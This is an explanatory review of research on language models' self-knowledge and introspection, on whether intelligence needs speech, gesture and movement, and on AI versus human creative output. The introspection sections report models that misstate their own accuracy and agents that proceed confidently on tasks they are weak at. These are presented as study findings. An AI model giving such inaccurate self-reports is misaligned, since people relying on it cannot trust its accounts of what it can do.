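
Models agree so often that any private knowledge is hard to detect. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) studied three models with seven to nine billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. On factual questions, two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, to predict whether that model would answer correctly. They trained other classifiers to make the same prediction from a different model's activations.

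Across all the questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, the model's own activations were consistently about 5% more informative for factual questions, but not for mathematics. This may be because the two models have memorised different facts, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself.

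The classifiers learned from marked answers how to read this private signal. If the models themselves can't use the signal, having it isn't monitoring in Ji and colleagues' sense.

*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) found a similar gap between what models report and what their answers show. It tested 33 models that process images and text, including recent ones such as GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Before answering any test questions, the models saw two examples of each kind of task, such as counting objects or reading charts, and predicted how many of 100 similar questions they would get right.

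GLM-4.6V-Flash predicted that it would score 80% on spatial relations and 82% on visual mathematics, but it scored 88% and 52%. Across the open models (those whose parameters are public), predictions identified the harder of two kinds of task only 52% of the time, with larger differences counting for more. The average accuracy of the other models identified it 94% of the time. Most models would therefore have predicted their own results much better by using the other models' average. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an overall accuracy of 86% and scored 87%, but it predicted its lowest score for searching high-resolution images, where it scored 94%.

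To isolate self-knowledge, Kim and Moon measured how much better or worse each model did on each kind of task than expected from the other models' results. They did the same for its predictions, then correlated the two sets of differences. If a model's predictions reflected only which tasks are generally hard, the correlation would be about zero.

| What the researchers used | Average score for open models |
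|---|---|
| Predictions made before any questions | 0.12 |
| Confidence stated after each answer | 0.13 |
| Probability the model gave its own answers, five questions per kind of task | 0.26 |
| The same probability, all questions | 0.36 |

The score for advance predictions is so uncertain that its true value could be zero. Each model's answer probabilities did contain some knowledge particular to that model, which another model's probabilities could not replace. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.78 from its answer probabilities and −0.03 from its predictions. This helps explain why Moran and Whiting found so little. They relied on what models stated, and these models' statements leave out much of the information in their probabilities.

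Kim and Moon trained three models to predict their own accuracy, then tested them on new kinds of task. The models learned roughly how accurate they were overall. But training on their own results did not reliably teach them more about their particular weaknesses than training on another model's results.

### Predicting one's own behavior

Other researchers have tested whether models have what philosophers call privileged access, meaning knowledge about themselves that an outsider cannot easily learn. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict how they would behave in hypothetical situations. They then tested whether each model predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on examples of that behavior. It did, but it had trouble predicting long outputs such as stories. The training also did not improve related skills, such as coordinating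 with copies of itself.

A model could make such predictions by silently working out its response. If someone asks whether its answer to a question would begin with a vowel, it can find the answer and check the first letter. This would give it an advantage over an outsider, but it wouldn't require any knowledge of how it produced the answer. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel raise this objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) and note that Binder and colleagues recognised the possibility. People can similarly predict what they would order by imagining the menu.

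*Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a later benchmark, gives a more favourable result. It reports that leading models gain privileged access to their own policies (the ways they tend to respond) without special training. Their success varied between models and tasks, so doing well on one such test doesn't establish a general ability to introspect.

Some models can also report what influenced their decisions. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights. A model might learn to give price twice as much importance as size. The models later reported their weights accurately, and they couldn't have inferred them from general knowledge of how people choose, because the weights were random. By contrast, the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study didn't know that position had influenced their choice of stockings.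 However, the models may have learned facts about themselves during training rather than observed their decisions as they made them.

### Can models detect a planted thought?

The most direct experiments alter a model's activations and ask whether it notices. Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic first published experiments of this kind in 2025. The method, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, has four steps:

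1. Researchers identify a pattern of activations that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters.
2. They tell the model that they may inject "thoughts" into its activations on some trials.
3. On those trials, they add the pattern while the model is processing the text. On the others, they add nothing.
4. They ask whether the model notices an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

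Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time and almost never reported an injection when there had been none, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). The models sometimes reported the injection at once, before they had written anything that could have revealed it, which is evidence that the report depended on an internal state. Lindsey warned that the models might still have invented other details in their descriptions.

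Several groups have repeated the basic result with open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a replication in Qwen-32B and signs of the same effect in larger models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work in which a small amount of training raised detection to up to 95.5%, with no false alarms. But the training may have given those models a new skill, so this doesn't show that they could already introspect that well.

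Singh and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that the models notice only that something is unusual. They added trials that left the activations alone but began with an odd instruction, such as one telling the model it was obsessed with a certain topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected real injections, but they often reported an injection after the odd instruction too. When asked to choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and no change, the models couldn't reliably tell the first two apart. Qwen2.5-72B didn't show even the original effect and almost never reported interference.

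The researchers could not run this control on the Claude models Lindsey tested, so it doesn't show how those models succeeded. But it does show that similar results can arise without specific awareness of interference.

Singh and colleagues also require introspection to involve a representation of the first internal state, not just a reaction to it. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever their overall size passes a limit. The program could detect injections reliably without representing its own states as such. This resembles Carruthers's objection to animal metacognition. On a functional definition, the program's report would still count as a simple kind of introspection, because it depends causally on the state it describes. But detecting one kind of disturbance is much less than knowing why one gave an answer or whether the answer is right.

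A second line of research fits even the functional definition less well. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) recorded models' activations while the models read sentences about ethical and unethical actions, then used those activations to sort the sentences into two groups. After seeing some labelled examples, the models could predict which group a new sentence belonged to. The researchers took this as evidence that the models could monitor their own activity.

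The labels also tended to follow the meaning of the sentences, so a model could succeed just by detecting whether an action was wrong. When Singh and colleagues removed that connection, the Llama models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the more common label. In a related version of the task, simple classifiers given only the words did as well as the models. The original experiments therefore don't establish privileged access. The failure with arbitrary labels doesn't rule it out either, because a system might be able to report meaningful internal states but not every pattern a researcher chooses.

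### Knowing a weakness and acting on it

Self-knowledge is of little use to an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps) unless it changes what the agent does. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested this link between monitoring and control in 16 models. It first measured each model's accuracy in eight subjects and labelled the subjects below that model's median as weak. The models then did tasks that combined two subjects, and could answer, use a tool or hand over part of the task. *MIRROR* counted a confident failure when a model went ahead by itself in a weak subject and got that part wrong.

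| Condition | Confident failures in weak subjects |
|---|---|
| The model receives no information about its abilities | 60.0% |
| It receives its own earlier scores | 60.5% |
| It receives the scores and an instruction on how to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside program uses the scores to decide | 14.3% |

Giving the models their scores made no difference, so a lack of information about their weaknesses can't be the whole problem. They did somewhat better with an instruction, which suggests that, like the models in Servajean and Servajean's experiments, they can make some use of this information when the instructions give them a reason to be cautious.

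The large improvement in the last row is weaker evidence about the models, because the outside program makes the decision for them and Wang does not count work that it hands over as a failure. About 39% of the handovers were unnecessary. When he assumed that the recipient would get the work right about half the time, overall success rose from 37% to 47.5%, a useful but much smaller gain.

It is also less clear how much the models knew without help. Wang's main index of self-knowledge, the MIRROR gap, is the difference between a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers and its accuracy when it responds freely. That difference could come from the question format. The experiment with the scores is better evidence of a control problem, because the relevant information was in the prompt. The only leading commercial model he tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer agents may behave differently.

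Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, call this pattern monitoring without control, using Nelson and Narens's distinction. They point out that many agents can review and retry a single step but have nothing that supervises the whole task. Such an agent might keep correcting its search terms without concluding that the information isn't available. They suggest testing whether agents stop when a task is unsolvable and adjust their effort when tasks vary in difficulty.

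Training can partly correct the problem. Wang cites Schmied and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between models' knowledge and their actions. In Kim and Moon's study, training also made models' predictions more useful for deciding which kinds of task to hand to a stronger system. On a scale where random order scores 0 and the best order scores 1, the average for three models rose from 0.10 to 0.59. Using other models' average accuracy for this still worked better.

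### Would people pass these tests?

Nobody knows how people would do on the tests of individuated metacognition. Neither Moran and Whiting nor Kim and Moon tested people. A comparable experiment would ask a group of people which questions they could answer, then check whether each person's confidence predicted their own success better than other people's confidence did.

People with very different backgrounds would probably find it easier to distinguish what they know from which questions are generally hard. A nurse and an electrician know that their expertise differs, while many models learn from much the same text. Twenty students who had just taken the same course would be a fairer comparison with these models, and their confidence might also mostly reflect which questions were hard for everyone. In Cash and colleagues' sketch game, people and ChatGPT were overconfident about many of the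 same drawings.

The injection experiments have no close human equivalent, because researchers can't add a precisely chosen concept to someone's brain activity. Human studies of introspection mostly test whether people know what caused their choices, and people often get this wrong. These findings suggest that we shouldn't expect models' explanations to be perfectly reliable, but they don't show whether a person would detect an injected concept more than 20% of the time.

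Wang ran a pilot of the MIRROR tasks with 20 people, who had no confident failures. But their scores on the earlier test of self-knowledge were at the top of the scale, so he had to use a fallback rule to choose their two "weak" subjects, and they might not have been weak in either. People who get almost everything right have few chances to fail confidently, so the pilot doesn't show that people act on their self-knowledge better than models do.

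People don't always act on their doubts either, as Ackerman's experiments showed. A fair comparison would need tasks that people and models fail about equally often, and in which both have a better option than guessing.

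## Do people need speech, gesture and movement to be intelligent?

Adults can lose speech, gesture and almost all movement and remain intelligent, and children who have never been able to speak can still learn a language. These cases are strong evidence that general intelligence doesn't require coordinated expression. It is harder to tell whether people have to act on the world in some way to become intelligent, because nearly every child does.

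### How speakers time their gestures

A student retelling a cartoon described a cat climbing up the inside of a drainpipe. Her hand rose as she said "up", and her fingers spread to form a hollow space as she said "through". McNeill, Quaeghebeur and Duncan (2008) use this example in *IW—"the man who lost his body"* to show how closely speech and gesture can fit together. The words describe the direction and the inside of the pipe one after the other, while the hand shows both at once. McNeill and colleagues report that gestures like this accompany about 90% of utterances when people describe things.

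*Early or synchronized gestures facilitate speech recall* quotes a rule proposed by McNeill that the stroke, the most meaningful part of a gesture, comes before the stressed syllable or ends at it, but doesn't follow it. The timing is less regular in real conversation. *Effect of auditory cues to lexical stress on the visual perception* cites Loehr's finding that the furthest point of a gesture and the nearest stressed pitch were only 17 milliseconds apart on average, but with a standard deviation of 341 milliseconds. If the intervals followed a bell curve, almost a third of them would be more than a third of a second from the average.

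Gestures also tend to start before the word they relate to. In *Hand Gestures Have Predictive Potential During Conversation*, Ter Bekke, Drijvers and Holler (2024) review a study of French conversations which found that, on average, the hand began to move 820 milliseconds before the related word and the stroke began 454 milliseconds before it. In Chinese conversations, 60% of strokes began at the same time as the word and only 36% began earlier. Some of the disagreement may arise because it is hard to decide which word a gesture belongs to, a problem that *Action-Depicting Gestures and Morphosyntax* describes.

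A gesture that starts before its related word could help the listener plan a reply. The gap between a question and its answer is usually no more than 200 milliseconds, but preparing a single word takes at least 600, so people must start planning their answers before the question ends. In recordings of 34 pairs of Dutch speakers, ter Bekke and colleagues found that questions with gestures got faster answers than those without. If prediction explained this effect, we might expect answers to come sooner when the gesture started further ahead of its word, but they found no evidence of this. They later tested prediction directly, with adults who listened to an avatar's questions, and concluded in *Co-speech hand gestures are used to predict upcoming meaning* (2025) that listeners do use gestures to predict what a speaker will say.

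### Do speech and gesture come from one process?

David McNeill, the psychologist who proposed the timing rule, argues that speech and gesture develop from a "growth point", a single unit of thought that contains an image and some language from the start. In the drainpipe example, the speaker's idea of rising inside something would already be partly visual and partly verbal. She would develop it into a sentence and a gesture together, rather than first having a thought, then putting it into words and adding a movement.

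McNeill and colleagues support this theory with evidence that speech and gesture are hard to separate. When people hear their own voice played back after a short delay, their speech is badly disrupted, but their gestures stay in time with it. When someone starts to stutter during a gesture, the gesture stops at once.

Other researchers see gestures as aids to speaking. *How do gestures influence thinking and speaking* describes several of their theories. Gestures may keep a mental image from fading while the speaker describes it, break a complicated scene into pieces small enough to describe in a clause, or reduce the mental effort of finding words. They could do this even if speech and gesture came from separate processes that cooperate.

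McNeill's theory comes closest to making gesture part of thought itself, but it covers only thinking while speaking. McNeill and colleagues treat speech without a gesture as a case where the image is present in its least physical form. So even if the theory is right, people can think while speaking without moving their hands.

### Gestures that nobody sees

People born blind gesture when they explain things, which suggests that gesturing is not only a habit people pick up by watching others. Iverson and Goldin-Meadow (1998) gave reasoning problems to 12 children and adolescents blind from birth and to 12 sighted ones of similar ages. All the blind participants gestured, at about the same rate as the sighted ones and with similar movements. To explain that someone had poured a liquid into another container, for example, members of both groups tilted a C-shaped hand in the air.

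The researchers then tested four younger blind children and told them that the experimenter was blind too. These children also gestured, although they had no reason to think their listener could benefit. The groups were too small to rule out modest differences in how often people gesture, but the study shows that people can gesture without ever having seen anyone do it and without a listener who can see them.

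Gesturing may also benefit the speaker. Goldin-Meadow, Nusbaum and colleagues, in *Explaining Math* (2001), asked 26 children and 32 adults to solve a mathematics problem, memorise a list of words or letters, explain their solution, and then recall the list. Participants could gesture during some explanations but had to keep their hands still on the table during others. They remembered more of the list when they gestured. The benefit was clear only for long lists, though a direct test didn't confirm that list length affected the benefit.

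Keeping one's hands still could be an extra task that uses up memory. To check this, the researchers looked at nine children and ten adults who had sometimes chosen not to gesture. On long lists, these participants remembered less when they didn't gesture, whether by choice or by instruction. Cook, Yip and Goldin-Meadow's later *Gestures, but not meaningless movements, lighten working memory load when explaining math* found that movements helped only if they fitted the meaning of the words.

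These are good reasons to think that gesture makes some thinking easier. Keeping their hands still affected how much else the children could hold in mind, but they explained the mathematics about as accurately without gestures (67% correct) as with them (64%).

### Ian Waterman's gestures

Ian Waterman, an Englishman, lost his sense of touch and body position from the neck down after an illness at 19. He could still move his limbs, but at first he could not sit up or feed himself because he could not tell what they were doing. Through years of practice, he learned to plan each movement and guide it by sight.

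In the late 1990s and again in 2002, McNeill and other researchers filmed Waterman with a screen that hid his hands from him. He could no longer do practical tasks. When he tried to unscrew the cap of a flask, his hand slipped off and went on turning in mid-air. But he still gestured as he talked, apparently in time with his words. At one point he slowed his speech by about half, and his hands slowed with it. His gestures were less accurate when he had to line up one hand with the other, such as when drawing a triangle.

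McNeill and colleagues concluded that the brain has a dedicated link between thought, language and the hands that is partly separate from the system that controls practical actions. Cole, Gallagher and McNeill similarly argue in *Gesture following deafferentation* that gesture is part of language and contributes to thought.

In *The importance of visual control and biomechanics in the regulation of gesture-speech synchrony*, Pouw, Harrison and Dixon (2022) measured the old recordings with motion-tracking software and found that hiding Waterman's hands did affect his timing. The interval between the fastest part of a gesture and the nearest peak in his vocal pitch had a standard deviation of 54 milliseconds when he could see his hands and 163 milliseconds when he could not. In the first set of recordings, nearly all his gestures clearly depicted something when he could see his hands, compared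 with about half when he couldn't.

They suggest that he felt his gestures indirectly, because a forceful arm movement shakes the head slightly and he can still feel his head. When his hands were hidden, his gestures stopped more abruptly, and his two-handed gestures kept better time with his voice when his head moved more. This explanation is a plausible alternative to a dedicated link, but the evidence comes from low-resolution video of one man, with only 24 gestures from when he could see his hands.

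Whichever explanation is right, Waterman continued to think and talk after losing almost all feeling in his body. But he had already had 19 years of normal experience, so his case can't show what someone could learn without it.

### Hawking, the alien and the brain in a vat

Chen and colleagues, in their article arguing that AGI already exists, reject the view that general intelligence requires a body. In a reply quoted by Daily Nous, they attribute this view to an "anthropocentric bias". They point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking, the best-known example in this dispute, communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They argue that we would also call an alien intelligent if it could talk to us only by radio, and that we would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat.

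In a comment on the site, Daniel Story objects that this reply conflicts with the article's definition, which requires the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. If controlling one's movements is one of those tasks, a disembodied alien might be intelligent without having general intelligence in the article's sense. Story suggests that the article can't define general intelligence by human abilities and then dismiss one of those abilities as a human peculiarity.

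Because their definition says "almost", Chen and colleagues don't require a general intelligence to do everything. Johnson reports their comparison with the octopus, which can control eight arms independently although people can't. But the definition doesn't specify how much a system may leave out. Motor control can be an exception if it is one ability among hundreds, but the exception is large if it includes cooking, surgery, carpentry and dance. Researchers also disagree about whether to count it. Google DeepMind's taxonomy does, but Hendrycks and colleagues' score does not. Story's objection therefore shows that the definition is incomplete, but not that a person or machine needs a body to reason well.

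Another commenter, Will Conner, thinks the argument misrepresents what critics believe. He says few critics think intelligence requires a human body, since many are willing to call some molluscs intelligent. As he understands their view, a general intelligence has to receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it. He also objects to comparing Hawking with a brain in a vat, because Hawking had a body and pursued his own aims with the help of technology.

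Conner's example of Stephen Hawking is a good counterexample to the claim that general intelligence partly consists of speech and gesture. Hawking fell ill with motor neurone disease at 21 and lost his speech in his forties, after which he controlled a computer with a hand switch and later with a muscle in his cheek. But he grew up able to walk and talk, and he always had some way of acting, so his case doesn't show whether people need a moving body to acquire general intelligence or some way of acting to use it.

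However, Conner's version requires much less than a moving body. The alien on the radio also gets feedback, because it can ask a question, hear the answer and change its mind. A system without limbs can meet the requirement if conversation counts as an environment. Otherwise, Conner needs to explain what physical feedback provides that exchanging messages can't.

### Adults who lose speech or movement

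Locked-in syndrome is a more extreme form of paralysis than Hawking's. It usually results from a brainstem stroke that paralyses the body and face but leaves the person conscious, often able only to blink and move their eyes up and down. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby, who had the syndrome, dictated a memoir by blinking his left eye when an assistant going through the alphabet reached the letter he wanted.

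In 2008, Caroline Schnakers and colleagues adapted standard tests of memory, attention and reasoning so that ten people with locked-in syndrome could answer with their eyes. As a group, they did not score significantly worse than healthy people. Some had cognitive problems, particularly those with additional damage elsewhere in the brain. Paralysis itself therefore doesn't seem to remove general intelligence.

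Damage to language can impair understanding and writing as well as speech, but other abilities can survive it. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with severe aphasia (loss of language after brain damage) who often could not work out from a sentence who had done what to whom. They could still do subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered. This shows that some precise reasoning can continue without grammatical speech, though not that the men's intelligence was intact in every respect.

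All these people could respond in some way, which any test requires. A person who could not move at all might be intelligent but unable to show it. Brain scanning partly solves this problem. In 2010, Martin Monti and colleagues asked a man whom doctors believed to be in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis for "yes" and walking around his home for "no". They could tell from his brain activity that he had answered five of six simple questions about his life correctly. This is far from proof of general intelligence, but he understood the questions and chose his answers without moving.

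### People who have never been able to speak

Adults who lose their speech had it while their intelligence developed, so people who have never been able to speak are better evidence of whether that development requires speech. In 1962, the linguist Eric Lenneberg described an eight-year-old boy who had never been able to speak because of a congenital condition. The boy nevertheless understood spoken English, including complicated instructions, so he had learned its grammar without ever practising it aloud.

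People often remember a list by repeating it silently, and this inner speech apparently doesn't require ever having been able to speak aloud. If it did, people who had never spoken should have poor memory for words. Dorothy Bishop and Jean Robson compared people with cerebral palsy who had never been able to speak with others who had cerebral palsy but could. They reported in 1989 that those who had never spoken had normal short-term memory for words and could judge whether words rhymed. Alan Baddeley and Barbara Wilson had already found similar abilities in people who lost their speech as adults.

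Sign languages show that language doesn't depend on speech. They have their own grammars and can express anything a spoken language can. Deaf children with signing parents learn to sign at about the same age as hearing children learn to talk. Strokes that damage the language areas of the left hemisphere can impair signing much as they impair speech. Many deafblind people follow signing by touch.

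Goldin-Meadow found that deaf children who couldn't hear speech and had no sign language created gestures with a language-like structure to communicate with their families. Their hearing mothers' gestures lacked this structure when the researchers analysed them without sound, so the children did not simply copy it. These children still need a full language that they can see or touch, because deaf children who don't receive one in their early years often have lasting difficulties with grammar. A child therefore needs some channel for language, but it doesn't have to be speech.

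Signing is itself a form of movement, though, so sign languages can't show that people could develop intelligence without moving.

### Children who have barely been able to move

Evidence from cerebral palsy is hard to interpret. Children with more severe forms are more likely to have an intellectual disability, but the brain injury that limits their movement may also have damaged their thinking directly.

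Spinal muscular atrophy is a better test. It destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles but mostly spares the parts of the brain used for thinking. In 2002, Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and adolescents with the disease and found that their average IQ was at least as high as that of their healthy siblings and of other children. That year, James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer reported that very young children with the disease, who had never walked, did as well as other children at keeping track of where an object was hidden.

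Neither study is a perfect test. Von Gontard's group included children with milder forms, some of whom had learned to walk. Children with the most severe form, type I, have moved far less, and a small 2017 eye-tracking study by Graziela Polido and colleagues found that they had more difficulty matching pictures than healthy children did. Lack of movement might explain this, but so might breathing problems, long stays in hospital or less schooling.

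The results make it implausible that a child has to walk or handle objects normally to develop general intelligence. They can't rule out that some minimum of action is necessary, because even a child who can't lift an arm can usually look towards a toy, cry for attention and learn that a smile brings her mother closer.

### Does thought have to begin with action?

Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on the body and its interactions with the world. Its best argument that intelligence requires movement is about how people acquire concepts. When a cup starts to look larger to a baby, the cup may be moving towards her or she may be moving towards it, and the picture alone may not tell her which. If she chooses to lean forward and the cup looks larger each time, she can learn what her own movement does. By pushing the cup off a table, she can learn about cause, weight and support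 in a way she could not by watching. According to this argument, concepts such as "near", "heavy" and "behind" get their meaning from such experiences, and more abstract thought builds on those concepts.

The classic evidence is an experiment with kittens that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised ten pairs of kittens mostly in the dark and put each pair in a small carousel for a few hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness, and its movements carried the other around in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

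The active kittens developed normally. They blinked at approaching objects, put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, and avoided the deep side of a glass-covered drop. The passive kittens failed these tests. Seeing the world change was not enough for them to learn to guide their movements by sight.

But the tests measured only the visual guidance of movement, not concepts or reasoning. The passive kittens also behaved normally after two days of moving freely in a lighted room, so their experience had delayed the ability without preventing it.

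Later research on babies bears more directly on concepts. In 1988, Rosanne Kermoian and Joseph Campos found that eight-and-a-half-month-old babies who could crawl or had used a wheeled baby walker were better at finding hidden objects than babies of the same age who couldn't get around. Babies with spina bifida, who often start crawling late, have also improved at such tasks after they began to crawl. In 2005, Jessica Sommerville and colleagues gave three-month-olds sticky mittens that let them pick up toys before they could grasp them unaided. Afterwards, these babies paid more attention to what another person was reaching for than babies who had not yet used the mittens did.

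Moving around and handling things therefore seem to help babies learn about space and other people's aims. It is less likely that babies need to do these things, given what children with spinal muscular atrophy achieve without crawling. Those children may learn the same concepts in other ways, such as by watching closely, asking questions and directing other people to move things for them. Miall, Afanasyeva and colleagues (2021), in *The role of somatosensation in automatic visuo-motor control*, describe an even rarer case, a woman known as KS who was born without the nerve fibres for touch and body position. They compared her control of movement with Waterman's but did not study her concepts. Studying her concepts would test the theory more directly.

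The most defensible form of the argument is that a learner must be able to influence what it experiences next. Children usually do this by moving their limbs, but asking a question also works. Alan Turing thought a machine might not need to move. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts that Turing considered building a robot that would learn by exploring the world, and called this probably the "sure" route to a thinking machine. Turing rejected it as too slow and proposed starting with a "brain" that had more or less no body, which could begin by playing games such as chess and learning languages.

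## Do models produce text, images, sound and video better than people?

Current AI systems are clearly capable of multimodal generation. They can write, draw, speak, compose music and make videos, usually much faster than people. In short blind tests, ordinary people often can't tell a model's work from a person's, and sometimes they prefer the model's. Skilled people still do better in some comparisons, and when work is long or must be exact, models make mistakes that a careful professional would avoid.

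### What counts as better?

People have no native way to output an image. Burnell and colleagues point out that even human writing is indirect, since it depends on moving a pen or pressing keys, while an AI system can output text directly. A person asked for a picture of a lighthouse in a storm therefore needs a tool, and the result depends on which one she has. She might spend an hour on a mediocre pencil drawing, but with a camera and a suitable storm she could take a photograph in a fraction of a second that is more realistic than any model's picture.

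Under Burnell and colleagues' protocol, people must get the same tools as the AI systems. This is fair when the tool is a calculator or a search engine, but when it is an image generator, the comparison mostly measures how well each side can describe a picture.

The result also depends on what the judges look for. In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) gave 100 German students 50 minutes each to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words. GPT-3.5, a 2022 model that needs only seconds for such a task, wrote 100 stories on the same topics. The 380 readers found the two sets equally novel and entertaining, but the students' stories absorbed them more.

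It matters just as much who writes and who judges, so sound experiments can support opposite answers about whether AI writes better than people. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies with conflicting results. Average readers preferred AI-generated texts in some of them, even over the work of famous writers, while literary experts consistently preferred professional writers to models.

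### Stories, poems and novels

In *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University asked 1,498 adults to read either a human-written story or one by ChatGPT. They report that readers found the AI story better and more absorbing. The published version had 1,682 readers and six stories, three from each source, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) puts the advantage at 6% for quality and 8% for engagement. With that many readers, the study can precisely measure a small difference between the six stories, but three human stories are too few to represent human fiction.

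The same problem affects several comparisons with famous authors. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) reports that 20 people rated two stories by GPT-4o slightly above one by Alberto Moravia. The novelist Mark Lawrence ran a larger but informal test with eight fantasy stories of about 350 words, half by ChatGPT and half by established authors, including himself. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, 964 people voted. The AI stories scored higher on average, and one of them was the favourite. Lawrence (2025) warns that the test wasn't rigorous, and that anyone guessing at random has about a 15% chance of identifying at least six of the eight stories correctly.

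In 2026, the New York Times published a quiz with five pairs of short passages, some by authors such as Ursula K. Le Guin. More than 86,000 people took it, and 54% preferred the AI passages, according to SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors*. FlowingData (2026) objects that short passages don't require sustained coherence and that longer ones would probably favour human writers for now.

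*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the most informative study of short prose, and it treated expert and ordinary judges separately. Graduates of leading American creative writing programmes and three models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. The judges were 28 trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 other college-educated people. They compared pairs of excerpts without knowing who had written them.

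The researchers first gave the models only instructions and examples, then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The table shows how often judges chose the AI excerpt for writing quality. The figures for prompting alone were calculated from the study's odds ratios.

| Judges | AI with instructions and examples | AI fine-tuned on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
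| Trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| Other readers | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning therefore reversed the experts' preference, apparently in part because it removed clichés and other features typical of AI writing. Software that detects AI text flagged 97% of the excerpts written from instructions alone but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned model.

This is strong evidence that a model can beat skilled writers at short excerpts in another author's style. The task suits a model because it can be fine-tuned on everything an author has published, and a human imitator can't learn from those works in the same way. Chakrabarty and colleagues answer that the task was more than imitation, because the writers also had to compose new material to a detailed brief. They acknowledge that the models they tested could not write a long, coherent narrative without human help. The ordinary readers hardly agreed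 about quality, so their preference for AI is an average over very different tastes.

Translation tests a model's longer prose without requiring it to invent a plot. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 translate roughly the first 8,000 words of 15 recent novels in French, Polish and Japanese into English, with several rounds of review and revision. Fifteen avid readers compared the results with the published translations, first reading each version through and later judging short passages side by side.

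Readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons of whole excerpts, a result that could be due to chance. They also preferred it in 522 of 772 comparisons of short passages, which is unlikely to be due to chance. They rated the human versions higher for smoothness and for acceptability as published books. After reading an AI version, they were still fairly or very willing to continue 54% of the time, compared with 66% for the human versions.

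### Voices

A voice clone imitates a particular person's voice from a recording. Lavan and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played listeners cloned voices, synthetic voices not modelled on a particular person, and real voices. Listeners judged 58% of the clones to be human, close to the 62% for real voices and well above the 41% for the other synthetic voices.

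In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners thought a voice clone and its original were the same person about 80% of the time. A human impressionist might find that hard to match, but the test measures resemblance, not how well a voice delivers a speech or acts a part.

### Faces, photographs and illustrations

People are even worse at recognising synthetic faces. Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that people with typical face recognition identified only 31% of them as fake, and people with exceptional face recognition only 41%, when guessing would have given about 50%. After five minutes of training on flaws such as odd hairlines and teeth, the figures rose to 51% and 64%. The faces came from StyleGAN3, a generator from 2021, so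 modern systems could fool most people with a portrait even if they were no better.

Other kinds of image are a little easier to judge. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a quiz in which more than 12,500 people judged whether images were real and were right 62% of the time.

For illustration and painting, the best-known test is still an informal one from 2024. The blogger Scott Alexander asked about 11,000 people to classify 50 pictures as human or AI, and the median participant got 60% right. Participants slightly preferred the AI pictures overall, and their two favourites were by AI. But Alexander had chosen AI pictures without obvious flaws, so the test compared human art with the generators' best output rather than their typical output. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read considers it well established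 that non-experts do badly at such tests and modestly prefer the AI output.

### Music

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) compared songs by independent artists with songs that users of the AI music service Suno shared online. All 308 listeners recognised the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony at the end of the test, a check that helped exclude people who weren't paying attention.

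When listeners picked one song in a pair as the AI song, they were right 53% of the time for randomly matched pairs, which is no better than guessing, and 66% of the time for pairs in a similar style. Similarity may make small differences, such as an artificial quality in the voice, easier to hear. These percentages leave out the 43% of answers in which listeners said that both songs were by AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. If those answers count as wrong, about a third of all answers were right. Listeners who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better.

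Figueiredo and colleagues also describe a study by Grötschla and colleagues in which listeners generally preferred AI songs to ones by independent artists. In *Melody or Machine* (2025), listeners heard pairs of songs and chose the one that sounded "more realistic". Several AI systems ranked above human musicians. Since the human songs were real, listeners probably took "realistic" to mean something like polished or typical of professional recordings. Neither study shows that models compose better than leading musicians.

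### Video

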